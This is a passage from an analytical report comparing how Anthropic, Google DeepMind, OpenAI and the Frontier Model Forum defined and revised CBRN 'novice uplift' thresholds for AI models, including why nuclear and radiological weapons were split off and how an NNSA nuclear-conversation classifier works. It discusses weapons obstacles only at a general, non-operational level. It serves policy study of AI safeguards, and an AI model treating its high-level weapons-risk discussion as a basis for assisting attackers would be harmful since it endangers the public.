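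Anthropic assumed an attacker with funding but without expertise, while Google DeepMind assumed one with few resources and did not mention expertise. A model could therefore reach one company's threshold without reaching the other's. If a model could teach a science graduate every technique needed for a weapon that still required an expensive laboratory, it would count towards Anthropic's threshold, because the assumed attacker could afford the laboratory, but Google DeepMind's low-resourced actor might still be unable to build the weapon. A model whose advice only a trained virologist could follow, but which let that virologist work with cheap equipment, could reach Google DeepMind's threshold and not Anthropic's.

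In this sense, version 2.0 kept part of the expert level. A virologist with little money is a low-resourced actor, so help to that person counted, even if it involved a known threat. Neither of the 2024 thresholds had covered help with known threats for people with doctorates. Help with inventing a new agent probably fit version 2.0 less easily, because the phrase "dual-use scientific protocols" suggests carrying out established procedures. Version 2.0 no longer covered well-resourced experts.

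Defining the threshold by an attacker's resources also makes experiments harder to design. Researchers can recruit people with a given degree and check their skills at the start, but to represent a low-resourced attacker they would also have to decide on a budget and the equipment it could buy. Google DeepMind gave no figures. If researchers gave everyone a working laboratory, as most organisers would for safety reasons, they would remove the limitation that the threshold describes.

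Google DeepMind changed the threshold again in version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025. The new threshold applied when a model gave "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in the company's reference scenarios, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The framework does not define "medium" or describe the scenarios. Other things being equal, covering a wider range of actors makes the threshold easier to reach, because a model only has to help some of them. A small organisation with its own laboratory, for example, might need only the knowledge that a model can supply.

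By "medium resourced actors", Google DeepMind probably meant less powerful groups than the "moderately resourced state programs" in Anthropic's CBRN-4. The terms sound similar, but treating them as equivalent would put help to novices and to some states on the same level. Google DeepMind kept security level 2 on the grounds that medium resourced actors were unlikely to threaten its models at the level of RAND's "OC3" groups, which include cybercrime syndicates. A state programme could presumably do at least as well as such a syndicate.

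The change from an actor's "ability" to "expected harm" may matter as much as the change in resources. In version 2.0, testers had to ask what a low-resourced attacker could do with the model. Expected harm also depends on factors such as how many people try, so a slight gain for each person could be enough if many did. The new wording also dropped "significantly" and "substantial", so taken literally it sets no minimum uplift.

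Google DeepMind (2025) presented the revision as a narrowing, announcing that it had "sharpened our CCL definitions" to identify the threats that most needed rigorous governance. In explaining the security level, the framework also describes low- to medium-resourced actors as those "likely to experience the most CBRN uplift", which is another clue to the company's thinking. The description resembles the U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice to measure what a model adds to an attacker's existing abilities. Measuring uplift this way gives a reason to expect the largest gains among people who start with little, but those gains do not necessarily add more harm than smaller gains for stronger attackers.

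Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind considers the severe risk from a model acceptable if the model reaches none of its thresholds, since it should then lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe scenario. This reasoning depends on the thresholds covering those abilities. Because the CBRN threshold leaves out well-resourced experts, a model that helped a wealthy group of specialists but nobody else would not reach it, and the framework would require no safety case. Google DeepMind notes that it also applies safeguards to models below its thresholds. CBRN uplift level 1 remained the only CBRN level until April 2026, when the company added a tracked level for less severe harm, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes.

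### OpenAI deletes Low and Medium

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, two weeks after Anthropic added CBRN-4. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". It reduced the number of levels from four to two and redistributed what the upper levels had covered.

| What the model can do | Level in December 2023 | Level in April 2025 |
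|---|---|---|
| Help experts with known threats | Medium | None |
| Help people with basic training with known threats | High | High |
| Help anyone at all with known threats | Critical | High |
| Help an expert develop a novel threat of limited danger | High | None |
| Help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| Complete the whole process without people | Critical | Critical |

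The High threshold now covered "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enabled "novice" actors to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research. It defined a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", close to its 2023 wording, "basic training in a relevant field". "Counterfactual" meant compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. In 2023 OpenAI had referred to textbooks and search engines. Specifying 2021 made clear that the baseline excluded ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022.

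In its change log, OpenAI said it was removing Low and Medium because "those levels were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". It did not argue that helping experts was harmless or that it had overestimated the danger in 2023.

In the change log, OpenAI also redefined the two remaining levels. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", whereas Critical ones create a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector". In 2023 OpenAI had ranked help with known threats mainly by how many people would gain access to them, but it now ranked dangers mainly by whether they were new. This explains why help to complete laypeople no longer ranked above help to students, a distinction Mowshowitz had criticised in 2023, and why novel threats moved out of High. But OpenAI kept only the highly dangerous novel threats, at Critical,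 and did not explain why it no longer worried that weaker ones would lead to catastrophic ones.

Ranking by novelty does not by itself exclude experts with known weapons, since more successful attacks by experts would also increase an existing risk. Their exclusion fits better with OpenAI's decision to track only areas of risk that met five criteria, one of which was that the outcome had to be "net new", as in Meta's framework. This criterion would rule out professionals who can already make a known weapon, but not novices. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly inspired the criteria, so Meta's influence on its reasoning is documented. However, OpenAI applied the criteria to whole areas of risk and did not cite them as the reason for deleting Medium.

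### Was Medium really unused?

OpenAI's explanation is largely right about what Medium required, since moving from Low to Medium had never called for new safeguards. A company may reasonably drop a level that changes nothing.

But Medium had also been the limit for release in OpenAI's first framework, so its definition set the standard that safeguards for a High model had to meet. The safeguards had to limit a model that could help a student so that, at worst, it could help only an expert. The standard was crude, but outsiders could at least read it. OpenAI had also used the level in practice. Its finding that o1-preview could help experts with planning related to known biological threats matched the definition of Medium.

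In version 2, the safeguards on a High model must instead "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI pointed out that reducing risk does not generally require making a model less capable. Checking who a user is, for example, may protect the public while leaving the model just as useful to a legitimate virologist, and the old scale described that kind of protection poorly. But "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted soon after the release, Zach Stein-Perlman called the High standard "super vague" and found it very unclear how much assurance about the misuse safeguards would be enough.

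Critics of the revision focused on changes other than the loss of Medium. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. According to Fortune (2025), he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall that it had updated the framework. His objection is relevant to models just below High, because further training on biology could push one over the threshold. OpenAI's text requires attention where there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly, but this depends on someone noticing the increase.

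Other critics, including Mowshowitz, disliked the removal of persuasion from the list of tracked risks. He argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that "You need to be tracking and evaluating risks long before they become problems", and worried that OpenAI would ignore dangers that were not yet serious until it was too late. He was writing about persuasion, but the same argument supports keeping a Medium level for weapons, since models are likely to help experts before they help novices, and that earlier help could serve as a warning.

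OpenAI retained some of that warning in another form. It will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that the model has crossed it. It also promised to publish the capability evaluations for major releases, so readers might still learn from the results that a model helps experts. But OpenAI no longer has to state this as a finding. When a model's automated scores stay below the marks for High, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend "no further action", even if the same scores would previously have led to a Medium rating.

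### The three thresholds compared

The table compares the lowest weapons thresholds after these revisions, with both of Google DeepMind's versions because the wording changed so much between them.

| Part | Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with basic STEM backgrounds, who have funding and up to a year | A low-resourced actor | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
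| With what weapon | Any CBRN weapon | Any CBRN weapon that can cause mass casualties | Any CBRN threat in the reference scenarios | Known biological or chemical threats |
| How much | "Significantly" | "Significantly", with a "substantial" gain in ability | Enough to add expected harm | "Meaningful" help that enables the person to create the threat |
| Compared with what | Online resources of 2023 | No generative AI | No generative AI | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
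| With what harm | Not stated in the threshold; the policy concerns catastrophes | A mass-casualty event | Harm at "severe" scale | More likely and more frequent terror attacks |
| Next threshold up | State programmes, from March 2025 | None | None | Highly dangerous novel threats from experts, or a fully automated process |

Anthropic and OpenAI came to describe nearly the same person in their lowest tiers. Anthropic added a description where it had none, while OpenAI mostly kept its 2023 description and gave it the name "novice". The two companies still define the level above differently. OpenAI's Critical level covers a single expert developing a highly dangerous new weapon. Anthropic's CBRN-4 covers teams, and it can include known weapons if the model greatly speeds up a state programme's existing work. Google DeepMind also holds that safeguards should begin with relatively weak attackers,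 but its framework uses "weak" to mean short of resources.

In 2023, OpenAI rated help for individual experts working on known weapons as Medium, and Anthropic could have counted it towards ASL-3. By September 2025, none of the three companies had a threshold specifically for such help. Of the three, only Google DeepMind counted it towards a threshold at all, and only if the expert had low to medium resources. Microsoft still had a level for it.

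Novice uplift is therefore the lowest tier more because companies changed the thresholds around it than because any of them decided to move it to the bottom. Anthropic put a threshold for states above it. At Google DeepMind, the threshold for weaker attackers was the lowest mainly because it was the only one left. OpenAI is the clearest case. It moved novel threats out of High, but help to people with basic training was High and required safeguards both before and after the revision. High became the first level on the list only because OpenAI deleted Low and Medium.

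## 2025: the Frontier Model Forum's statement of consensus

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published the issue brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* on 12 May 2025, four weeks after OpenAI's revision. The Forum wrote that company frameworks "typically include slight variations on the same core" threshold for biological weapons, which it called "non-expert uplift". Later in the brief, however, it reported "full consensus" only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors.

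### The Forum and its work on biology

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum on 26 July 2023, the day after Amodei's Senate testimony. In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), they promised to share safety knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society. Confino (2023) suggested in the Fortune report *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the group "may be the first true A.I. lobby".

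Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. According to its *Membership* page, these six are still the only members. A member must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years, so the Forum depends financially on the companies whose thresholds it describes.

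The Frontier Model Forum's biology group set out to develop "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds", according to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page. A Forum update reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum* mentions a standing group of biosafety experts and workshops with researchers from universities, industry and government. The Forum publishes on this subject only after specialists have checked that a text will not help an attacker or draw attention to dangerous ideas. Outsiders cannot follow the discussions behind its published conclusions.

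The Forum worked on tests before it published anything about the threshold those tests were meant to inform. In December 2024 it released a taxonomy of biosafety evaluations. In March 2025 its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed three levels of disclosure for the results. The same month, its members agreed to exchange information about threats, "capabilities of concern" and weaknesses in their models, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. The Forum published its brief on thresholds in May.

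### What the brief claims

Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, a model crosses the core threshold if it significantly enables people "with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources. This is closest to Anthropic's wording. Both refer to "individuals or groups" and list the same three activities, joined by "or". Amazon requires that the person can both produce and deploy a weapon, so a model that helped only with obtaining one could cross the Forum's threshold but not Amazon's.

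The Forum counts specialised knowledge, troubleshooting and instructions as help if they meaningfully reduce the "expertise, resources, or time" that a low-skilled attacker needs. That phrase covers both the attacker Anthropic describes, who lacks expertise, and the one Google DeepMind describes, who lacks resources.

The Forum also warned that information alone might not be enough to overcome practical barriers, such as access to a laboratory and dangerous materials, though it did not mention tacit knowledge here. It therefore recommended using the threshold mainly to inform decisions about "conducting further risk assessments or implementing further safeguards", and considering it alongside other thresholds. Some members' own policies are stricter. A developer could follow the Forum's advice by carrying out another assessment, whereas OpenAI's policy bars it from releasing a High model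 without safeguards against misuse.

The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, but says nobody yet knows which combination is enough. It lists five abilities as strong indicators. Three are helping to acquire materials, helping with design and troubleshooting, and helping to release a weapon. The other two are expert-level scientific reasoning, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments, and independent biological research.

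The last two are odd indicators of help to novices. A model might guide a beginner through a documented procedure without being able to predict the result of a new experiment, and a model that could predict it might be most useful to a professional. Uplift studies with non-experts measure help to novices more directly, and the Forum recommends them particularly for testing help with troubleshooting.

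### Testing the claim on the six members

An appendix to the brief quotes each member's thresholds as of May 2025. The table below compares them on the points most relevant to the Forum's summary. The baselines come partly from the Forum's technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025).

| Company | Less capable attacker | Baseline | Must the person succeed reliably? | Position among the company's weapons tiers |
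|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anyone who is not a specialist | Other public research and tools | Yes | Only tier |
| Anthropic | Person with a basic STEM background | Online resources of 2023 | No | Lower of two |
| Google DeepMind | Low-resourced actor | No generative AI | No | Only tier |
| Meta | Small cell of low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other AI models | In one of two scenarios | No fixed tier |
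| Microsoft | Low-skilled actor, and separately a medium-skilled one | Currently available tools, including open-weight models | No | Top for low skill, second for medium skill |
| OpenAI | Person with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | No | Lower of two |

All six companies had a threshold that a model could reach by helping a fairly weak attacker, so the Forum was right that they shared a concern. Its phrase "slight variations" is harder to defend, because Google DeepMind did not mention expertise, while the Forum's summary is about people with little expertise. Also, only four of the six set their lowest or only tier at help to weaker attackers.

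The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged three of the disagreements. One was over how much help counts as "significant", and the Forum suggested that an agreed definition might be useful. It wrote that all the thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but Microsoft's Medium level, listed in the Forum's own appendix, requires only "some assistance" to an expert.

The members also disagreed about the baseline, and three of them let it move as other tools improved. In its June report, the Frontier Model Forum called the danger of a moving baseline "risk creep", where many models each add a little risk but none adds enough to cross a threshold.

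Suppose 5 in 100 untrained people can complete some stage of the work without AI, and each of five successive models enables 3 more to do so. A company that considers an increase of 5 percentage points significant would never act if it compared each model with the one before it, even though 20 in 100 people would succeed with the fifth. If it compared each model with the original baseline, it would act at the second, when the total increase reaches 6 points.

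The Forum also saw problems with a fixed baseline. It could put careful developers at a disadvantage if their rivals did less, and it doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. The Forum called for more consistent practice across the industry.

The third disagreement the Forum acknowledged was over real-world feasibility, which only Amazon and Meta had made a condition. The Forum thought feasibility might be important and that developers should consider the whole chain of steps behind an attack, including protections unrelated to AI. That could give a more realistic estimate of the danger, but it could also lead developers to accept a model that would be dangerous if one of those protections failed.

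### Microsoft's top tier

The Frontier Model Forum did not discuss the disagreement over how high to rank novice uplift, although the appendix to its statement quotes Microsoft's levels in full, including Critical, the highest, which covers help to a low-skilled actor.

Whether this contradicts the Forum's summary depends on who has "limited scientific expertise". If the phrase includes science graduates, the relevant level in Microsoft's framework is High, and Microsoft is fairly close to Anthropic and OpenAI. If it means laypeople, Microsoft puts the consensus threshold at the same level as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel weapon. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum distinguishes people with no scientific background from those with a general STEM background, but it doesn't say where "limited" expertise ends, which is partly why its summary fits all six companies.

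The claim of full consensus holds because it is modest, since companies can agree to measure help to low-skilled actors without agreeing on whether it is the first danger to guard against or the last. The Forum noted that several frameworks have lower tiers that prompt action "well before intolerable risk levels are reached", which is a fair argument for the order of Microsoft's tiers. It did not mention that Microsoft's earliest warning would come from help to experts.

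Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of the six members, also had thresholds for more capable attackers. The Forum mentioned such thresholds as worth watching, particularly for novel or highly dangerous weapons. In its appendix, it included Anthropic's threshold for states and the expert levels of Microsoft and OpenAI but left out Meta's scenarios for highly skilled attackers, noting only that it had omitted "several threat scenarios". A reader of the appendix would think Meta was concerned only with people of low and moderate skill.

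The six members also made up only about half of the developers that had frameworks by the end of 2025. The others included xAI, whose framework did not describe an attacker's skill.

### Did the Forum create the agreement?

The Frontier Model Forum seems mostly to have recorded an agreement that already existed, since all six thresholds in its appendix were public before the brief. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each set a threshold for people with little training by October 2024. The Forum did not release its first paper on safety frameworks until 8 November 2024, according to its *Publications* page.

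The Frontier Model Forum's early papers on thresholds did not promote a novice tier. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (7 February 2025) compared thresholds based on compute, risk, capability and outcomes but did not specify an attacker's skill level. Its example of a dangerous capability was giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen, regardless of who asked for them. The Forum described its June report as "a survey of common risk taxonomies and thresholds", which also suggests that it was following its members.

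Members may still have influenced one another in private. The Forum existed before any of them had published a framework, and its biology group was meant to develop common thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to share its confidential list of dangerous CBRN capabilities with the Forum. Amazon and Meta had been members for about nine months when they published their frameworks. Any of these contacts could have spread the idea of a novice threshold, but no public document shows that any of them did.

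Later revisions are a better test of the brief's own influence, because members who treated its wording as a standard would have moved towards it. Two members did not adopt the name and definition the Forum had given the shared idea. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision still did not mention expertise, and Microsoft's February 2026 framework kept its general reference to "an actor".

The brief is also weak evidence that novices are the right place to start. The Frontier Model Forum did not estimate the number of potential attackers or compare the harm that novices and experts could do. It referred readers to Sandbrink's analysis and RAND's planning exercise for similar discussions, but the RAND exercise had found no significant benefit from the chatbots of 2023. Companies that read the same studies and talk to the same specialists may agree because the evidence is good, or because they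 share assumptions.

### Skilled attackers in the Forum's later papers

In the May 2025 brief, the Forum wrote that future work might explore other threat models. By the end of July 2026, it had published no paper specifically on thresholds for skilled attackers. Its next biology paper, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), classified safeguards.

The Forum returned to the question of expertise on 31 July 2026, in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*. The paper is about the use of specialised biological programs by AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks using other software. Like Sandbrink three years earlier, the Forum distinguished two dangers. Agents could lower barriers to entry by choosing tools, running them and explaining the results to someone who could not have used them alone. They could also raise the "ceiling of harm" by helping sophisticated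 attackers design something worse.

The Forum described three sources of danger, without ranking them: non-experts, expert state or non-state actors, and AI systems that carry out parts of the work with little human involvement. It noted that experts might use agents to reduce practical obstacles or make an attack harder to detect or trace. A test of scientific knowledge would not measure these advantages. The Forum advised developers to evaluate agents and biological tools together, and to check whether an agent could rebuild a tool whose makers had restricted access to it.

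The Forum expects that non-experts may use AI agents to adapt biological tools, including to modify or enhance organisms in ways that were previously beyond them. This complicates the division between novices with known weapons and experts with novel ones. For example, a novice with a moderately altered version of a known biological agent does not exactly fit either of OpenAI's thresholds. The Forum identified this problem but did not propose a threshold for it.

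### Who should set the thresholds?

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its June 2025 report that the "ultimate determination" of how much risk is acceptable requires public discussion and input from many groups. Its member developers still have to choose thresholds before any such discussion has settled the matter, and their choices determine when they must spend money on safeguards or delay a product.

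Formal standards are one alternative to rules each company writes for itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared the two, examined how each could inform the other, and made recommendations for future standards on managing frontier AI risks. A common standard could set the baseline and define "significant", the two points on which the Forum most clearly wanted more agreement.

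In September 2026 three of the Forum's members began planning a stronger body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that they were considering one modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

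Li Jia's fuller account on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that SAFA would accredit auditors, clarify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and set criteria for which models need evaluation. Some people in the industry fear it could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such bodies necessarily solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.

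Meta, a Forum member since 2024, is not one of the three companies behind the plan. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If Meta stays out, a standard defining "novice" would not bind it, even though Meta was one of the six companies whose agreement the Forum announced in 2025.

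## Why nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons fit the novice tier differently

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2025 covered only biological threats, but four of the Forum's six members applied their thresholds to all CBRN weapons. A novice threshold is most useful where a lack of knowledge or skill is the main obstacle, because a language model can supply some of both. That description fits some biological weapons fairly well but fits nuclear weapons badly. OpenAI had narrowed its novice threshold to biological and chemical weapons four weeks before the brief, and Anthropic did the same in February 2026. Google DeepMind and Amazon still use one threshold for all four kinds of weapon.

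### What stops a novice

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. States have produced it only in large and expensive facilities. OpenAI points out that basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. Someone who acquired that expertise from a model would still lack the material and specialised equipment.

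A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb" made with ordinary explosives, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and industry hold radioactive sources under licence, so the main obstacle is obtaining one. Such a device would probably kill few people compared with the other three kinds of weapon, and most of the damage would come from contamination, fear and the cost of cleaning up.

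Chemical weapons are closer to what a novice threshold describes, since making them takes real skill. But governments also control the sale of many precursor chemicals, and the harm depends on how much an attacker can make and how well they can spread it. Aum Shinrikyo had money and a well-equipped laboratory, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed thirteen people. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities a chance to detect them first.

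Unlike a nuclear, radiological or chemical weapon, a contagious biological agent multiplies after release, so a small amount can do enormous harm. Anthropic illustrates the scale of a pandemic with an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, including the damage to people's health. Anthrax, however, does not normally spread from person to person, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. In this respect anthrax is more like a chemical weapon than a pandemic virus. Anthropic gives priority to biological threats "with pandemic potential", a narrower category than biological weapons.

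| Weapon | Main obstacles for a novice | How much a model's advice could help | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Fissile material, large facilities, classified expertise | Very little without the material | Little, if the weapon works |
| Radiological | Access to radioactive sources | Little | Few deaths, though possibly high costs |
| Chemical | Skill, controlled precursors, producing and spreading enough | Considerably with skill, less with the rest | The quantity released |
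| Biological, not contagious | Skill, access to the agent, producing and spreading enough | Considerably with skill, less with the rest | The quantity released |
| Biological, contagious | Skill and access to the agent | Considerably, if advice can replace practical experience | Immunity, medicine and public health measures |

The condition in the last row is the subject of the old dispute about tacit knowledge. If advice cannot replace practical experience, contagious agents also fit a novice threshold poorly, though for a different reason than nuclear weapons do.

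### What a materials barrier does to the numbers

An attacker needs both the materials and the ability to use them. If the two are independent, the chance of success is the chance of having the materials multiplied by the chance of being able to use them. In the example below, the probabilities are invented and the model helps equally with both weapons.

| | Contagious biological agent | Nuclear weapon |
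|---|---|---|
| Chance of obtaining the materials | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| Chance of mastering the work without the model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of mastering the work with the model | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Chance of success with the model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Successes the model adds per 10 million attempts | 99,000 | About 1 |

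The model adds about 100,000 times as many biological attacks as nuclear ones, even though it makes success 100 times more likely for both. A developer who looked only at the relative gain would consider the two equally dangerous. For that to be true, a nuclear attack would have to do 100,000 times as much harm as a biological one, which is impossible if the biological attack could kill a million people.

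The example assumes that the model gives no help with obtaining materials. If the model also raised the chance of getting fissile material to 1 in 1,000, it would add about 1,000 nuclear successes instead of one. The example also assumes that people start with nothing. For a government that already has fissile material, the main remaining obstacle may well be expertise. Nuclear help therefore fits more naturally in a threshold for states than in one for novices.

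### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, applied the same four levels to all CBRN weapons, although the company noted at the time that materials were a bigger obstacle for nuclear weapons than for biological and chemical ones. In April 2025 OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons as a "Tracked Category", with High and Critical thresholds, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "Research Categories". These are areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five of OpenAI's criteria for tracking: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

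OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria nuclear weapons fail. It mentioned the physical barriers but put at least as much weight on secrecy, arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context". Secrecy makes the risk hard to measure, because a company cannot easily test whether a model gives useful answers if its staff may not know the right ones. OpenAI still expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, so it gave them priority in its research.

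OpenAI gave no separate reason for moving radiological weapons, which it called "related but distinct". The point about secrecy applies less well to them, since a dirty bomb does not require a secret design. OpenAI may have thought that such a bomb would not kill thousands of people, but its definition of severe harm also includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it did not discuss whether contamination could cost that much.

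The change means no level of nuclear or radiological ability automatically prevents OpenAI from releasing a model. If OpenAI finds a dangerous ability, its "potential response" is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building these weapons, and tests whether they do.

The nuclear category covers models that could enable someone to develop or gain access to a nuclear threat, or significantly speed up the process, "while remaining undetected". Its description does not mention novices, and it fits a state with a secret programme much better than a science graduate.

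### Anthropic's change from CBRN to "chemical and/or biological"

The novice threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed nuclear and radiological weapons from it. The threshold now applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy chemical and/or biological weapons" with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The change log calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to Anthropic's announcement, but neither mentions the removal.

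In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research non-profit GovAI, Williams and Freund noticed the missing explanation and guessed that Anthropic now thought nuclear and radiological risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic had given a reason in a footnote to the Risk Report that accompanied the new policy. It wrote that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more, whereas radiological and nuclear threats are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". Its stated reason was therefore that a model could add little to these risks, and it did not claim that the weapons do less harm.

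This fits Anthropic's criteria for choosing which threats to concentrate on, which include high expected damage, a clear role for AI beyond that of other technologies, and historical precedent. Anthropic also gives more weight to threats that are hard to notice early. It argues that concentrating on a few risks lets it develop better safeguards. Nuclear weapons do poorly on the criterion of a clear role for AI, at least for novices.

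The new wording also brought the policy closer to what Anthropic was already doing. The ASL-3 safeguards it first activated in May 2025 were nominally for CBRN weapons, but Anthropic later wrote that biological weapons had been "a major initial focus" of both the safeguards and the tests behind them.

The footnote gives a better reason for removing nuclear weapons from the novice threshold than for removing them from the policy. Anthropic's previous version also had a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for help to state programmes. A state might have access to materials that no novice could obtain, so the materials bottleneck is a weaker reason to leave nuclear weapons out of that threshold. But the higher weapons threshold in version 3.0 also covers only chemical and biological weapons. The new policy does mention "weapons development" as one example in its threshold for models that automate research,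 but Anthropic says its tests for that threshold will focus on AI research for now.

Anthropic says its narrower focus is "for the time being" and that it is working with the US Department of Energy to make sure it understands nuclear risks. Its usage policy still prohibits all CBRN misuse.

### Why chemical weapons stayed

Both companies kept chemical weapons in their novice thresholds, but neither treats them as equal to biological ones. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Anthropic's Risk Report presents five kinds of evidence about its models' "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", all of them about biology. They include a trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, two sets of virology tests and a group of laboratory tasks involving DNA and protocols.

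This is reasonable if harm matters most, but it could cause a developer to notice chemical help too late. After studying Aum Shinrikyo, Richard Danzig contrasted growing bacteria, which requires a feel for the work, with chemical work, where a suitably trained person can follow a recipe. If that contrast is right, written advice may become useful for chemical weapons before biological ones. A model could then help a chemistry graduate with a known chemical weapon while scoring below the mark on every virology test. The biology results would not necessarily require either company to add safeguards, even though the model had met the wording of the company's threshold.

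Anthropic has said that it will continue to examine chemical threats, and its later Risk Report still has a section on chemical and biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its proposals for regulation are narrower. Its June 2026 framework for what the law should require of developers lists biological weapons as one of four categories of catastrophic risk but has no separate category for chemical weapons (Anthropic, 2026).

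### Nuclear expertise held by government

For nuclear weapons, Anthropic has also tried an approach that does not depend on a capability threshold. It works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. By November 2024, the two were testing whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). A month earlier, President Biden had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings.

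In August 2025 they announced that, with the department's national laboratories, they had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, to detect worrying discussions of nuclear weapons (Salem (2025), *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*). According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be dangerous, and the developers wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to test the system without using customers' conversations. The agency then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly and helped to refine it.

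This division of labour avoids the problem OpenAI had described. The NNSA knows which details matter, and it can tell a company whether a prompt is worrying without revealing the secret that makes it so. But Anthropic developed its account of the biological weapons threat with a consultancy and a biosecurity non-profit, and through a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum. Much of the relevant knowledge of biology is in universities and published papers, so no single agency could do for biology what the NNSA does for nuclear weapons.

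Anthropic reported that the classifier identified nuclear-related conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and seemed to work well on real conversations with Claude. An accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, missing a dangerous conversation and flagging a harmless one. Harmless questions about nuclear power, medicine and history must be far more common than dangerous ones, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce many of them. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, it would produce 1,000 false alarms for every million. FedScoop notes that the system can flag harmless conversations by mistake. Outsiders also cannot fully check whether the NNSA's list covers the right dangers.

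The classifier works the same way whether the user is a novice or a physicist, and Anthropic deployed it without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. When the company removed nuclear weapons from its policy six months later, it already had a specific safeguard against nuclear misuse. But the threshold in the new policy does not require that safeguard, so Anthropic could weaken it without breaching the commitments attached to its weapons thresholds.

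Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for other developers, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily adopt the tool. A developer outside the United States might find it harder to get the same help from the NNSA.

### One threshold or several?

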